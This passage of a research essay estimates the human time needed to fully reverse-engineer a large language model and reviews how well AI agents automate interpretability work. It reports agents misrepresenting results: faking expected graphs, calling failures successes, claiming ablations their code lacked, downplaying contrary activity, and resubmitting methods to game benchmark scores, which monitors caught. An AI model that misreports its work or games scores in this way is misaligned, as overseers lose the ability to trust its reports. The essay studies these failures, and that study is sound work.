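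3. The model's predictions should barely change, whatever combination of settings the program picks. It picks some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
4. Training adjusts the parts and their importances to pass this test with as few important parts as possible.

The third step includes the kind of worst-case search that the Mary and John circuit failed. The model ended up with 9,972 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token.

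That total stayed about the same when Braun and colleagues gave the method up to four times as much capacity. The number of features in a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, grows with the size of its dictionary. A stable count would give N in the person-year formula a definite value.

The number of parts might not be much smaller than the number of neurons, however. The model has 12,288 neurons, and Linsefors (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that its feed-forward blocks have fewer live parts than neurons. If the overall ratio of parts to neurons were the same in Kimi K3, it would have about 206 million parts. Spending an hour on each would take 103,000 person-years instead of 127,000.

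The method helps more with attention, where heads usually do several unrelated things. Braun and colleagues found 386 live parts in the six attention heads of one layer, most of them spread across several heads. One part in the queries responds to forms of "to be", and one in the keys responds to "it". Together they make the layer attend from "is" back to "it", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

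The decomposition is still inaccurate. When Braun and colleagues kept only the parts that mattered at all for each token, the model predicted text about as well as it had 12 per cent of the way through training. The figure for GPT-4 with a dictionary in one layer was similar, at 10 per cent. Braun and colleagues replaced every layer, but in a vastly smaller model. A short search for damaging settings did not break the decomposition, but a longer one did. Braun and colleagues don't think it should have to survive every possible search.

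Their most worrying result for anyone estimating the work concerns the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts are enough to reproduce this prediction and explain it neatly. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others respond to "lost" by promoting words such as "her". With only those six parts switched on, the probability rises to 0.895. But when the program chooses the most damaging settings for all the other parts, the probability falls below 0.0005, because the six parts do nothing to hold back other computations that lead to different words.

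An explanation that held up much better needed 150 parts, which Braun and colleagues did not try to understand in full. At an hour each, the six would take a day and the 150 nearly a month. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, so the times reported for explaining a behaviour may be short partly because the explanations left so much out. Some of the work would carry over to similar sentences. The explanation for "The prince lost his crown" needed 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared in the one for the princess sentence.

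In an announcement read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" to use on models that people care about. But it has trouble separating circuits that are active on every token, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains. It finds parts by detecting when the model can do without them, and the model can rarely do without these circuits.

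### Training a model that is easier to explain

Developers could also reduce the work by building a different kind of model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built the small weight-sparse transformers that contain the quotation-mark circuit. Having so few connections lowers the multiplier k, which making neurons readable does not change. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

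Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability. If that held for a model like Kimi K3, a final training run that costs about $15 million would instead cost $1.5 billion to $15 billion, and every answer would cost at least 100 times as much to produce. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights.

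They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They left the ordinary model unchanged and trained a sparse model together with simple maps that translate activity between the two at each layer. Researchers can then translate a change to a readable part of the sparse model into a corresponding change in the ordinary one. Early results on small models were promising. On a frontier model, researchers would also have to show that the sparse copy reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

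## How much of a researcher's work can AI agents do now?

A study of one mechanism has roughly five steps. In the 2022 study of the Mary and John circuit, researchers chose a behaviour of GPT-2 small, located the 26 attention heads responsible, guessed what each class of heads does, tested the guesses and wrote up the result. People directed every step. Ordinary programs can now do most of the locating. For the other steps, researchers can use interpretability agents, which are AI agents that form hypotheses about a model's insides, run experiments on it and report an explanation.

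### Locating the parts

Conmy and colleagues turned the search for a circuit into an algorithm in 2023, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm treats a model as a graph. Heads and feed-forward blocks are the nodes, and an edge carries the output of one node to the input of another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the step needed to get from hand-traced circuits to larger models. A person supplies prompts that show the behaviour, and a matching set of altered prompts that don't. Then:

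1. The program starts with every edge in place, at the node nearest the output.
2. It picks one edge into that node and replaces what the edge carries with the activity from an altered prompt.
3. It measures how far the model's predictions now are from those of the full model. If this distance D grows by less than a threshold τ, so that D(after) − D(before) < τ, the program removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
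4. It does this for every edge into the node, then moves back towards the input until it has tried them all.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges of this kind. On the greater-than task, the algorithm kept 68, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The match was good evidence that the method worked, but researchers learned nothing new about the model from it.

The algorithm has to run the model at least once for every edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Kimi K3 would have about 100 million, even if each feed-forward block counted as a single node with all its experts. Faster methods estimate the effects instead of measuring them. Attribution patching uses

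estimated effect of an edge ≈ (altered activity − original activity) · gradient

where the gradient gives the change in the model's performance for a small change in what the edge carries. One backward pass through the model produces the gradients for all the edges at once. The estimate goes wrong when a large change has a different effect from many small ones, so a later version, called EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the original and the altered activity.

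A person still has to decide which prompts represent the behaviour, and that choice can change the result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. A circuit that the program found using Mary-and-John sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those sentences, but only 0.63 on sentences with three people.

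*MechRL* (2026) points out another limitation, which matters more for a whole model. Existing methods start from scratch for every behaviour, so finding one circuit doesn't make the next any easier to find. *MechRL* uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which edges to remove, in the hope that some of the skill will carry over to new behaviours.

None of these programs explains what it finds. The 68 edges for greater-than are a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what information passes along them.

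### Describing a feature by experiment

The first agents to make and test guesses worked on easier material than circuits. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, consists of functions with known descriptions. An agent can choose inputs for a function and see the outputs, but it can't look inside. Language models often worked out a function's general behaviour but missed details that applied to only some inputs. MAIA, an agent from 2024, studied neurons in image models by generating and editing pictures to see which ones activated them, much as Cammarata and colleagues had done with drawings of curves. Its descriptions were about as good as those of human experts.

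In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published a more ambitious system for language models in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. The system has one loop for finding features and another for explaining them.

In the first loop, a user asks for features related to a topic such as Spanish. The agent collects groups of prompts, records how active every feature is on them, and uses statistical tests to pick the features that are more active on one group than on the others. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps between 0.2 and 4 per cent of them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked the features it kept for five language families and for code, mathematics and harmful content. In every category, the features were more active on relevant prompts than on random ones.

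In the second loop, the agent starts with a description of a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then scores the description on seven measures and revises it to improve the weakest scores. One feature's first description was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French in discussions of technical problems.

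The overall results for this loop are weaker than they look. A revised description ranked above the original for 83 per cent of features with Claude Sonnet 4, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance.

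There is better evidence for the finding loop. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on a weight-sparse transformer that Gao and colleagues built at OpenAI, it recovered neurons that people had earlier identified by hand. In another test, the agent found a feature related to requests about explosives in Gemma 2 2B. Pushing the model's activity away from that feature weakened its refusal of such a request, but the model still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illegal request. This is causal evidence, but it comes from only a handful of prompts.

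Parkhamchuk and Payne built their own agent to fix the faults they had found in 38 per cent of standard descriptions. It could test its own sentences, look up which words a feature promotes, strengthen or weaken the feature while the model was writing, and save notes. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6 per cent across three automatic tests and EleutherAI's standard pipeline averaged 83.8 per cent. The agent and the pipeline each came first on 13 features. Human experts averaged 67.6 per cent and came first on one, but fuller descriptions like theirs tend to score lower on these tests.

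The agent's logs are more informative than its average score. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its description 45 times to gain 2 percentage points, without running any more experiments. In several others it reached a correct description halfway through but ended with a worse one. About 15 per cent of features are best described by their effect on the model's output. The agent had tools for detecting this effect but rarely used them, because doing so didn't raise its score. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might have done better.

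Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, at least 65 times as much as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's, which cost $0.006. At those rates, describing Kimi K3's 254 million neurons would cost about $1.5 million with the cheaper agent and between $99 million and $430 million with the more expensive one. So the budget depends heavily on how long an agent investigates each part, and neither project showed that longer investigations produce more accurate descriptions.

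### Explaining a circuit when the answer is known

Explaining how several parts work together is a much bigger job than describing one feature. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The transformers' developers had trained each one to carry out a short program, for a task such as counting or sorting, in specified components. The researchers could therefore compare the agents' explanations with the correct ones, which the agents were unlikely to have read during training.

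An agent received a list of a circuit's components and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it recorded activity, proposed a role, and designed and ran an experiment to test that proposal. If the result counted against the proposal, the agent tried again, up to three times. The circuits had 163 components in all, or about two each.

| Model behind the agent | Right type of role | Description score | Worked out the task | Code that ran without error |
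|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five types of role would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The description score gives half credit for a partly correct answer. Nobody measured how well human researchers would do.

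On a sample of 17 components, people judged that nearly all of the three stronger models' hypotheses followed from what the models had observed. The models had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed, often because of simple errors such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that nearly always ran, but its experiments averaged only 1.24 because many tested just part of the hypothesis. Testing also took up much of the human time in the curve-detector study.

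An agent can also get the right answer without testing its explanation on the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same information their own agent had but no prescribed procedure. It identified the task as often as their agent did, in 77 per cent of cases, but it changed something inside the model to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed the model's activity, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

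They also tested the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Some of the components look important, but changing them makes little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small transformers, got seven wrong because it mistook activity that only correlated with the answer for the cause of the answer. A good score on artificial circuits therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will do on a real one, although ten components is a small sample.

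### Finding a feature for a concept

In September 2026, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues) tested ten agents built on newer models, using 20 concepts. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which features these activated, and could try as many times as they liked.

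The score is the average of three parts. "Rank" compares the feature's prominence on relevant text with that of a reference feature that experts chose. "Activation" measures how well the feature separates relevant texts from misleading ones, such as an English text about Portuguese. "Steering" measures whether adding the feature to Gemma's activity makes Gemma write about the concept or in the language.

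| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reference features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The lowest of the ten agents, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 50.3.

The real gap between the agents and the experts is probably smaller than the gap in their overall scores. The reference features get 100 for rank by definition, which accounts for over 40 per cent of Kimi K3's deficit. Some of the reference features were also ready-made steering examples from Neuronpedia, presumably picked because they steer well. The benchmark doesn't record how long the experts took, so we can't use it to estimate how much time an agent saves.

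The agents' records include both good and bad research. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tested "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", found that the feature was active on those too, and rejected it because it seemed to detect the letters "cat" rather than the animal. On the Portuguese task, the same model chose a feature even though it had measured higher activity on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). Another model, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that was strongly active on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and described this activity as negligible in its report.

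Agents based on models that do better on general tests tended to do better on this test, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This suggests that scores will improve as models do, and the test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. But Tan and colleagues told the agents what to look for. In complete reverse engineering, agents would have to work out what most parts represent without being given a concept to look for.

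### Running a whole study

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do all five steps. A person gives it a topic and the criteria for success. Separate agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, then propose a hypothesis, run experiments using a library of 32 established methods, check whether the conclusions hold with other methods, data or models, and revise what failed. The hypotheses draw on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work.

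One of its case studies examined how Pythia 1B handles false beliefs. Suppose a prompt says James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James thinks and "New Jersey" when asked where the final is. The system found one attention head that matters mainly for questions about the person's belief. Switching it off cut accuracy on those questions from 86 to 34 per cent and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100 per cent. One would expect this if the model, without those heads, simply repeated the place named in the prompt.

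This resembles the early stages of the Mary and John study, and the agents did it with little human help. The ablations show that the heads matter for these questions, but a full explanation would also need to include how the heads distinguish one kind of question from the other.

Agents can also improve the tools. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked overnight to design better sparse autoencoders. The test used artificial data with about 16,000 known features, so a program could calculate exactly how well each design recovered them. By morning the score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional suggestions from the author, it reached 0.97. One improvement came from an algorithm published in 2010 that the author had never heard of.

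It isn't clear that these designs work on real language models. One seemed to fail on them, and testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000. A commenter warned that an agent trying so many ideas on one benchmark will find some that score well by luck, and the author agreed that this had probably happened.

Still, the conditions were close to ideal for an agent, with a clear number to improve and an experiment that took only 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, also guided by a score, improved models on benchmarks for all ten kinds of bad behaviour the researchers chose. There is no such score for an explanation of an unknown mechanism.

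People also decide what is worth studying, so even very capable agents will work on complete reverse engineering only if somebody assigns them to it. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

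### What researchers report from daily use

Researchers at Goodfire wrote *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) after using agents every day for several months. They benefited most from letting the agent work in a notebook, a document that mixes code, results and text and keeps a model loaded between experiments. Without one, an agent might spend several minutes loading a model, fail on a trivial error and have to start again.

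Goodfire's agent, Scribe, produced some surprisingly useful results. It was given a model of DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of a bacterium, and told to find interesting features. It rediscovered one that researchers at Goodfire and a partner institute had reported. Agents also know something about nearly every subject. A machine learning specialist might not recognise the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent identified them as the three signals that tell a cell to stop building a protein.

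The most common problem was excessive optimism, which took three forms:

- Some agents cut corners. One that could not download a dataset proposed to draw the graph it expected to see.
- Some presented failures as successes, for example by describing a poor score as "meaningful signal" or reporting the one input in a hundred that worked.
- Some took bugs for discoveries and accepted a result of 100 per cent accuracy without asking what had gone wrong.

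A bug can also lead an agent to reject a good idea. In the sparse autoencoder project, Claude said one idea had failed, but a programming error had kept the experiment from testing it. Claude found the error only after the author suggested checking whether the code was running.

Goodfire had some success using a second agent to review the first one's work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4. These were 2025 models, and Goodfire expected many of the agents' bad habits to disappear as models improved. The results from 2026 suggest that simple coding errors and misread measurements were still common, at least in the models tested.

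Agents also had trouble with memory. Much of what a researcher knows about a project comes from old conversations and abandoned ideas that nobody wrote down, so agents can't access it. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw a smaller version of this problem within single runs, where the agent forgot its early findings unless it had saved them as notes.

It is also unclear how much today's tools for looking inside a model help agents. Barez and colleagues cite a study of activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Access to such tools gave interpretability agents no clear advantage, and agents can sometimes investigate a model just by observing its behavior. Observing behavior may be enough to find out whether a model is deceptive, but complete reverse engineering has to explain the model's parts.

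Goodfire's researchers found that the time people had for checking was becoming the main limit on how many experiments their agents could usefully run. The same thing seems to happen outside research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week.

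The table summarises how far automation had got by late 2026.

| Step | Done by machine | Done with supervision | Still done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Searching earlier research | Proposing hypotheses and follow-up experiments | Setting the aim and deciding what counts as success |
| Locate the parts | Estimating the effect of every edge and removing the weak ones | Finding the best feature for a given concept | Deciding which prompts represent the behaviour |
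| Guess what they do | Short descriptions of single neurons and features | Roles of the components in small circuits | Explaining large circuits with many interacting parts |
| Test the guess | Scoring descriptions against recorded activity | Designing and running ablations | Deciding whether the evidence rules out other explanations |
| Write it up | Logs and graphs | Draft reports | Taking responsibility for the conclusions |

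## Can compute replace researcher time if people must check the results?

Agents can now run many of the experiments that researchers used to run by hand, and getting more agents only takes money. Goodfire expects "scaling laws" to emerge for interpretability, so that a developer could predict how much more interpretable a model would become with a given amount of compute. Language models' error already falls in a regular pattern as developers add compute to training. If explaining the models worked the same way, compute could replace the 127,000 person-years needed to spend an hour on each of Kimi K3's neurons.

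Mechanistic interpretability suits automation well. Chenhao Tan argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that it is a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some compute, and agents can test many claims by intervention. An agent that thinks an attention head copies names, for example, can switch the head off and see whether the copying stops. But Tan also thought that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Whether spending more money would produce more understanding therefore depends on what can check the results, and the answer differs with how the money is spent.

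### Running many agents in parallel

The simplest plan is to run more agents. Having several agents build the same software mostly wastes effort, but Goodfire points out that agents investigating the same question tend to try different approaches. One useful finding can justify running the whole batch, and if all the agents reach the same conclusion, they have replicated it. This is weaker than replication by separate research groups, because copies of one model share knowledge and tendencies and may all make the same mistake.

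Unchecked results also accumulate. Goodfire considers this less serious in research than in software, where people soon lose the ability to change a program they don't understand. An unreviewed experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question. Unchecked results are a bigger problem in complete reverse engineering, because the explanation of one neuron depends on the descriptions of the neurons that feed it. In the sample that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand, 38 per cent of descriptions were faulty. If that rate held for the descriptions of a neuron's ten important inputs, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were sound would be 0.62¹⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

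Tan's group is building another agent, MechEvalAgent, to do the reviewing. It checks whether the code carries out the plan, whether a second agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding helps predict what happens in new cases. It has exposed basic failures. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit when it had only looked up whether a component was on its own list. Others reported ablations that their code didn't contain.

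A program can catch errors like these fairly easily. Judging whether a finding applies to new cases is harder, because human reviewers disagree about what counts as applying. Tan also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent.

### Giving agents a score to improve

Another plan is to have a program check the results by calculating a score. This worked well in Anthropic's August 2026 study, although its agents were training models to behave better, not explaining them. For each of ten failings, such as deception, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score from several benchmarks and tried again. For all ten failings, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

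The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while people closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

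Here compute did replace researcher time, because people checked the benchmarks and left machines to check most of the results. People read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark, and did not have to rerun the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One monitoring model compared the paper with the code, and another looked for cheating and confirmed it for 39 methods. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same thing to try for a higher score by chance.

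Nobody has a benchmark like these for explanations of a whole network. A score could instead reward an interpretability method for helping with tasks whose answers a program can check. One proposed reward for a method I is

R = E over t from T [ R_t ( E over x from t [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ], where v = I(M)

The terms are easiest to read from the inside out:

- M is the model under study. The method first analyses M without seeing any task, and v is what it produces, such as a dictionary of features.
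- t is a task about M's behaviour, and x is one example of it. I(x, t, v) is the answer that the method gives with the help of v, and the inner E is an average over examples.
- R_t scores the result. It rises if v lets an agent do the task more accurately, or with less compute, than an agent that can only observe M's behaviour.
- T is a collection of such tasks, and the outer E is an average over them. The tasks that count are ones that the method's inventor, itself an AI agent, has never seen.

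A task might be to predict which of several training examples would improve M most, or how well M could perform with the best possible prompt. Finding the true answer takes a lot of computation, but researchers only need to find it once and can then test every new method against it. The score can't come from a judge model, because agents would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

This would reward useful methods even if nobody could understand them, so an unreadable general-purpose predictor might earn a high score. The reward also wouldn't measure coverage, because a method could score well while ignoring millions of parts that none of the tasks depends on.

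Level 2 can be scored more directly, by how much performance a model keeps when descriptions replace its parts. A program can calculate this score without human help, and Paulo and Belrose calculated it this way for one block of Pythia. Agents could keep trying to improve the score for as long as someone paid to run them. However, the agents might find wording that works for the scoring model but tells people little.

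### Training a model to read activations

Developers can also train a model to do the interpreting. Steinhardt (2025) favours this approach in *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, partly because the search for full explanations seems indirect and possibly hopeless. Research on specific behaviours, meanwhile, tends to neglect how networks build complex computations from simpler ones.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question contains placeholder tokens. After the copy's second layer, a program adds an activation v to the vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

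h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Training used about a million examples with known answers, such as the words that came just before or after the recorded activations. Training for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 chip-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars.

One test used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, oracles did best with the largest and most varied set of training data, which gives some hope of a scaling law.

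*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that people can inspect. An encoder reduces the activity at each token to 16 concepts out of a possible 32,768, and a second model, the decoder, answers questions from those concepts alone. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a harmful request, the reason in its output was usually the user's safety, but the reason in the decoder's output was legal liability. The researchers could check the list and see that concepts related to liability were active. The concepts became easier to interpret with more training text, but the improvement began to level off at around 100 million tokens, which is very little text by the standards of language models.

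A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation h in words, and another to rebuild h from the words alone. If z is the description, training tries to make

‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

as small as possible. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8. This is close to the kind of scaling law that Goodfire expects, but what improves so predictably is the rebuilding, and nothing in the formula requires the words to be true or even readable. In practice the descriptions often get the theme right and invent details, such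 as a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether a high score for rebuilding activations means that the descriptions are accurate. Training normally starts with descriptions written by Claude, but for this test the experimenters asked Claude to write false ones. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. In the normal one, the stage of training that improves the score reduced the share of plausible statements from 21 to 7.6 per cent. Both were small autoencoders for a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower score, 0.61, but more of its statements were judged plausible: 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details.

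Oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training method, but its oracle still often invented things. An oracle can also appear to report a model's internal reasoning when it has only reconstructed the nearby text and answered from that. A concept may also be present in an activation even if the oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words.

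Even a perfectly accurate oracle would leave most of the reverse engineering undone. It could identify a secret word in an activation, but not which weights put it there or how later layers use it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method trades this kind of explanation for speed and simplicity.

### Comparing agents with experts

One obvious way to check an agent's analysis of a circuit is to compare its conclusions with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this on six published analyses, including those of the greater-than and "Mary and John" circuits in GPT-2 small. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 received a list of each circuit's components and described what each one does, making an average of 14 tool calls per component, mostly to run experiments. GPT-5 then tried to match each description to one from the published study. The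 agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely.

Some of the disagreements turned out to come from the experts' mistakes. One study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's output cast doubt on this label. When the researchers tested the head on 150 ordinary passages, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The agent would have scored higher if it had repeated the published label.

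Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the heads and what each one does without running anything. It had never mentioned recognising the task while working on it, so someone reading its analysis could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. To test whether the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results. The agent's score fell sharply once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level, it may have relied on memory or still been able to detect the pattern through the noise.

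The comparison also did not assess how the agent reached its answers. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments, scored about as well.

The researchers therefore tried a test that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A program can make every possible exchange within a circuit and calculate how well an agent's grouping of the heads fits the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and the agent's averaged 0.03. The score is useful for choosing between several runs of the same agent. But it only tests which heads belong together, so a correct group would score just as well with a completely wrong description.

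### Judgements that no program can score

People also have to decide which questions are worth an agent's time, and no program can calculate the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could take over this kind of judgement. AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for researchers. With so few pairs, most models were hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

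A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used very few tokens, so both might do better with more time. Choosing between proposals is also a different skill from checking an explanation. Still, Claude did little better than guessing in *TASTE*, where the standard was expert opinion, but outperformed experienced researchers within hours in Anthropic's other study, where a program could score the results.

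Expert opinion isn't a very reliable standard either. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. It reached 77 per cent only after Baig and colleagues dropped the close calls, keeping the ratings that people were confident about. Someone checking millions of explanations would have to judge the close calls too.

### How much time could automation save?

In computing, Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that can't be speeded up limits how fast the whole job can go. The same reasoning applies to human time. If checking takes a share c of the hours, and automation reduces the human time for everything else by a factor of s, then

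total saving = 1 / (c + (1 − c) / s)

Suppose that checking takes 5 per cent of researchers' time. If machines do everything else with no human help, automation can cut researcher time by at most a factor of 20 (1 / 0.05). If people still have to spend a tenth as long as before on the other work, the factor falls to about 7.

Nobody has measured c, and 5 per cent may be too low. Much of the work on the curve detectors was ruling out other explanations, which is a form of checking. If checking took half the time, automation could at most double what people get done.

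The table applies the 5 per cent figure to Kimi K3's 254 million neurons. At an hour per neuron, that is three minutes to check each explanation.

| How people check the explanations | Human time |
|---|---|
| No automation, an hour per neuron | 127,000 person-years |
| Check every explanation once | 6,300 person-years |
| Check every explanation, and recheck the 38 per cent that fail each time | 10,200 person-years |
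| Let a machine accept 19 per cent and check the rest once | 5,100 person-years |
| Check a random sample of 10,000 | 3 months |

Checking every explanation once would take 300 people 21 years and cost more than running the agents. By Anthropic's figures, an hour of an agent's time costs $4, and three minutes of a researcher's time costs $7.50.

The fourth row uses a result from Bauer and colleagues. On the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of an oracle's single answers were right. When they asked each question ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions still had an answer. If the same rates held for explanations of neurons, this check would save people about a fifth of the work and let through about 2.8 million wrong explanations. A better machine check could save far more, but people would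 need a way to know how often it fails.

People can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample, the only method in the table that makes the human work small. A sample of 10,000 gives the rate to within about one percentage point, whether the model has a million neurons or a billion. People could also use such samples to test the machine checkers, much as Anthropic's researchers read examples from each benchmark instead of rerunning every method.

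But a sample doesn't reveal which of the other explanations are wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent, Kimi K3 would have 2.5 million wrong explanations. If only 100 neurons took part in some dangerous behaviour, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 250 chance of including any of them. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one explanation in a million is wrong, people would have to check 3 million and find no errors. That would take 75 person-years, and about 250 explanations could still be wrong.

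Sampling is therefore enough to produce a mostly correct description of the model, but not the kind of guarantee Olah had in mind, because one overlooked part would invalidate the argument for it.

### Would an account that only machines can read count?

If human checking is the bottleneck, one option is for machines to use the explanations as well as produce them. *Returning to ARC* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and use them to detect misalignment. A program could in principle do the detecting, so people might never need to read the explanations. Even at one sentence per neuron, a full account of Kimi K3 would be too long for anyone to read.

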